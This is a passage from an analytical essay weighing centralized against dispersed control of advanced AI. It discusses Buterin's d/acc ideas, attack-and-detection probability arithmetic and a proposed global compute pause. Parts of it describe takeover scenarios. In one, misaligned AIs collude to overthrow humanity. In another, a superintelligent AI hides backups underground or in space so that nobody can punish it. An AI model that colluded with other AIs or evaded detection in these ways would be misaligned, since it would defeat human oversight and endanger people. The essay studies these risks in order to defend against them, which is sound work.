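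If AIs are obedient, the risk of conspiracy also shifts from the AIs to their owners. Finnveden worried that several misaligned AIs would coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that any one of them could do better by informing on the rest, especially since people can offer rewards and back them with legal institutions. With obedient AIs, the owners of the two best ones could agree to split the world between them without either AI objecting.

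The two kinds of attacker differ in other ways that affect a defender:

| | Misaligned AI | Human hegemon with an obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of trustworthy defenses | Perhaps none, if all capable AIs are misaligned | Any holder with a capable and independent AI |
| Need for living people | None, once robots can do the work | Wants at least some people alive, and can fall ill too |
| Who might reveal the plan | Another AI, or people studying its behavior | Also staff, soldiers and business partners |
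| What others can threaten | Its computers and copies | Also the owner's life, freedom and property |

Most of these differences favor holders facing a human hegemon. The exception is that a human hegemon may already have legal authority over an army or police force, and so may not need to deceive anyone about who is giving the orders.

### Weak domains and strong ones

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Buterin about an objection from the cryptographer Wei Dai. Dai argues that AI will probably speed up research in every direction, and that a single line of research could cause extinction or destabilize the world if it favors attack strongly enough. On this view, a holder is safe only if it can counter every weapon that AI can design.

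Buterin replied that domains where defense is strong can make up for those where it is weak, and have done so many times. Cannons made castles much less useful, but he doubts that warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

Which of them is right depends on how the attack works. Suppose that to take over a holder, a hegemon must break into its network, cut its communications, seize its computers and keep anyone from coming to its aid. If each step has an independent 80 percent chance of success, the whole attack works 41 percent of the time. If the holder then improves only its cyber defense, so that the break-in works 5 percent of the time, the whole attack works 2.6 percent of the time. This supports Buterin, because the holder became much safer without improving its other three defenses.

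Then the hegemon's AI designs insect-sized drones that kill the holder's staff, so the hegemon no longer needs any of the four steps. If the drones work 60 percent of the time, a hegemon that tries both methods succeeds 61 percent of the time, and the excellent cyber defense adds almost no protection. Many well-defended routes can also add up to a large risk. With 20 independent ways to attack, each with a 2.6 percent chance of success, at least one works about 40 percent of the time.

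The steps may not be independent, either. If they are, and each of the four has a 30 percent chance of success, the attack works less than 1 percent of the time. But if breaking into the network also gives the attacker control of the phones, door locks and neighbors' alarms, the other three steps succeed automatically and the attack works 30 percent of the time. Buterin's second condition, that the attacker can't hack everyone's defenses at once, is meant to exclude this case.

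A defender gains most from protecting a step that every route shares. For an aspiring hegemon, that may be the last step, governing the people it has defeated or running an economy without them. If that step succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the 61 percent chance of a successful attack becomes a 6 percent chance of lasting control. Someone who only wants to destroy can skip it, so Wei Dai's objection applies more to a terrorist or a murderous AI than to an aspiring hegemon. Obedient robots would make the last step much easier, though, and a hegemon that has them may be nearly as hard to stop as an attacker that doesn't care who survives.

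Buterin also thinks defense may do reasonably well in the end, but that sudden jumps in technology tempt people to strike before then. This period of rapid change may decide the outcome for holders, because better defenses that arrive later don't help a holder who has already lost, such as a lord whose castle fell to a king's cannon before engineers built stronger fortifications.

### The attacker's dilemma

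A 2.6 percent chance of success offers little protection if the hegemon can keep trying. Over 27 independent attempts, it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The IRA made this point in 1984, after bombing the hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, when it said that it had to be lucky only once while its targets would have to be lucky every time.

Some security researchers argue the reverse, that an intruder has to stay hidden through the whole attack while the defender needs to notice only one sign of it. David Bianco calls this the *attacker's dilemma*. Richard Bejtlich, who described the same idea in 2009, added that bigger intrusions are more likely to be noticed. If each of ten steps carries a 10 percent chance of detection, the attacker finishes unnoticed 35 percent of the time.

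This gives dispersed power a possible source of stability even where no defense is very good. If attackers expect detection and punishment, they may prefer to cooperate. Let G be the attacker's gain from success, L its loss if others punish it, and x the chance that they do. If every unpunished attack succeeds, attacking is worthwhile only when

(1 − x) × G > x × L

A 40 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter an attacker who gains 40 if unpunished and loses 60 if punished. The ten-step attacker, whom someone detects 65 percent of the time, should therefore not attack if punishment always follows detection. But if the other holders act on only half of the attacks they detect, the chance of punishment falls to about 33 percent, which is too low to deter the attack.

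Obedient AI makes a takeover harder to detect because fewer people are involved who could report it, which the usual examples overlook. Suppose a takeover needs 50 people, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is about 64 percent. If AI does most of the work and five people are enough, the chance falls to about 10 percent. In 2023, Buterin raised a related fear that the tools that let a company with 500 employees serve over a hundred million customers might also let a five-person board rule a country.

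Critics object more fundamentally that superintelligence breaks the argument's assumptions that victims survive the attack, can reach the attacker and can watch the places where it might prepare. A superintelligent AI might invent a weapon that leaves nobody able to retaliate. It or its owner could also build factories and keep backups underground or in space, out of sight. L in the formula would then shrink toward zero. Even without new weapons, nobody can punish a completed takeover, so the other holders have to detect it and respond while it is under way. The objection is somewhat weaker for a human hegemon, who can't back up their own body, but a cautious one would wait until retaliation was no longer possible.

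When punishment works, it is usually because other people carry it out. Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves", partly because he thinks a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting wolves. Kokotajlo replied that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, since giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. Hunting murderers requires police, courts and people willing to pay for them. If holders are safe only because attackers fear punishment, they still face the collective action problem, since each is tempted to leave the punishing to others.

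In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable for catastrophic damage that an AI causes with it. This would reduce what holders have to agree on, because each owner would have its own reason to secure its machines. But enforcing liability would still require a court that the hegemon doesn't control.

### Offense dominance as a case for centralization

Some people conclude that dispersing AI is a mistake because they fear cheap, enormously destructive weapons. They argue that as training advanced AI gets cheaper, more actors could design weapons that nobody can defend against, and eventually someone would use one. To prevent this, the first states with superintelligence would have to stop others from getting it, which would require overwhelming power.

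Supporters of this view consider three alternatives and reject them:

- Better defenses would have to work against every cheap superweapon, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. An answer to insect-sized drones wouldn't help against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing immune systems might not recognize.
- Deterrence works today because so few actors have nuclear weapons. If each of nine states had a 0.1 percent chance of using such a weapon in a given year, the total risk would be about 0.9 percent. With 10,000 independent holders, it would be over 99.99 percent.
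- Controls on materials would have to cover every laboratory on Earth if the weapons were cheap enough. At that point, they argue, restricting the AI would be no more intrusive.

They add that releasing a powerful model is irreversible, so doing it before the defenses are in place everywhere would be reckless. One advocate argues that rule by a few people would probably be tolerable, because in a very rich world even slightly generous rulers could give everyone a good life. That seems too optimistic, because it assumes that the rulers and all their successors would be at least slightly generous, and people would have no remedy if they weren't.

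In *d/acc*, Buterin mainly objects that the center is often the source of the risk. He cites research, funded by several major governments, that made viruses more dangerous and may have caused the Covid pandemic. In *My response to AI 2027*, he adds that building a single AI hegemon would leave everyone without countermeasures if that AI turned out to be misaligned. The same would be true if its owner turned out to be a tyrant.

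The public may also not consent to a single dominant AI holder. In each of nine online polls that Buterin ran in 2023, most respondents said they would rather have advanced AI delayed ten years for everyone than monopolized by one group, whether a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small and mostly reached people who follow such debates.

Centralizing AI and dispersing it both risk disaster. Suppose central control has a 20 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, while dispersed AI brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The cumulative risk from dispersal stays below 20 percent for the first 22 years and exceeds it after that. But if better defenses halve the annual risk every ten years, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 14 percent. The case for centralization therefore depends on predicting that defenses won't improve enough against weapons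 that don't exist yet.

Some positions fall in between. One critic of full centralization suggests that if capabilities are fairly even, holders could form defended enclaves. Supporters of concentration have proposed putting a few powerful AIs under broad political control, for example by having a legislature set their priorities. Kokotajlo wants international coordination to govern the most advanced AI, and says this would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that five countries, including both leaders in the AI race, can veto anything the Council does.

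Buterin himself accepts some central control. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover all of these chips or none, so the signers couldn't shut down one holder's chips and spare another's.

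Such a switch could greatly help small holders. In the earlier example, a hegemon with 60 units faces holders with 4 each. If all of the hegemon's strength comes from industrial chips and a pause removes 95 percent of it, the hegemon is left with 3 units. A holder that runs its AI on consumer hardware keeps all 4 and would be safe alone at any attack ratio above 0.75:1. But governments would have to agree on the switch before they knew who the hegemon was, and it wouldn't affect anyone who had chips without the lock. Buterin expects military-linked actors, whom he considers the main source of danger, to push hard for exemptions from any treaty on advanced hardware.
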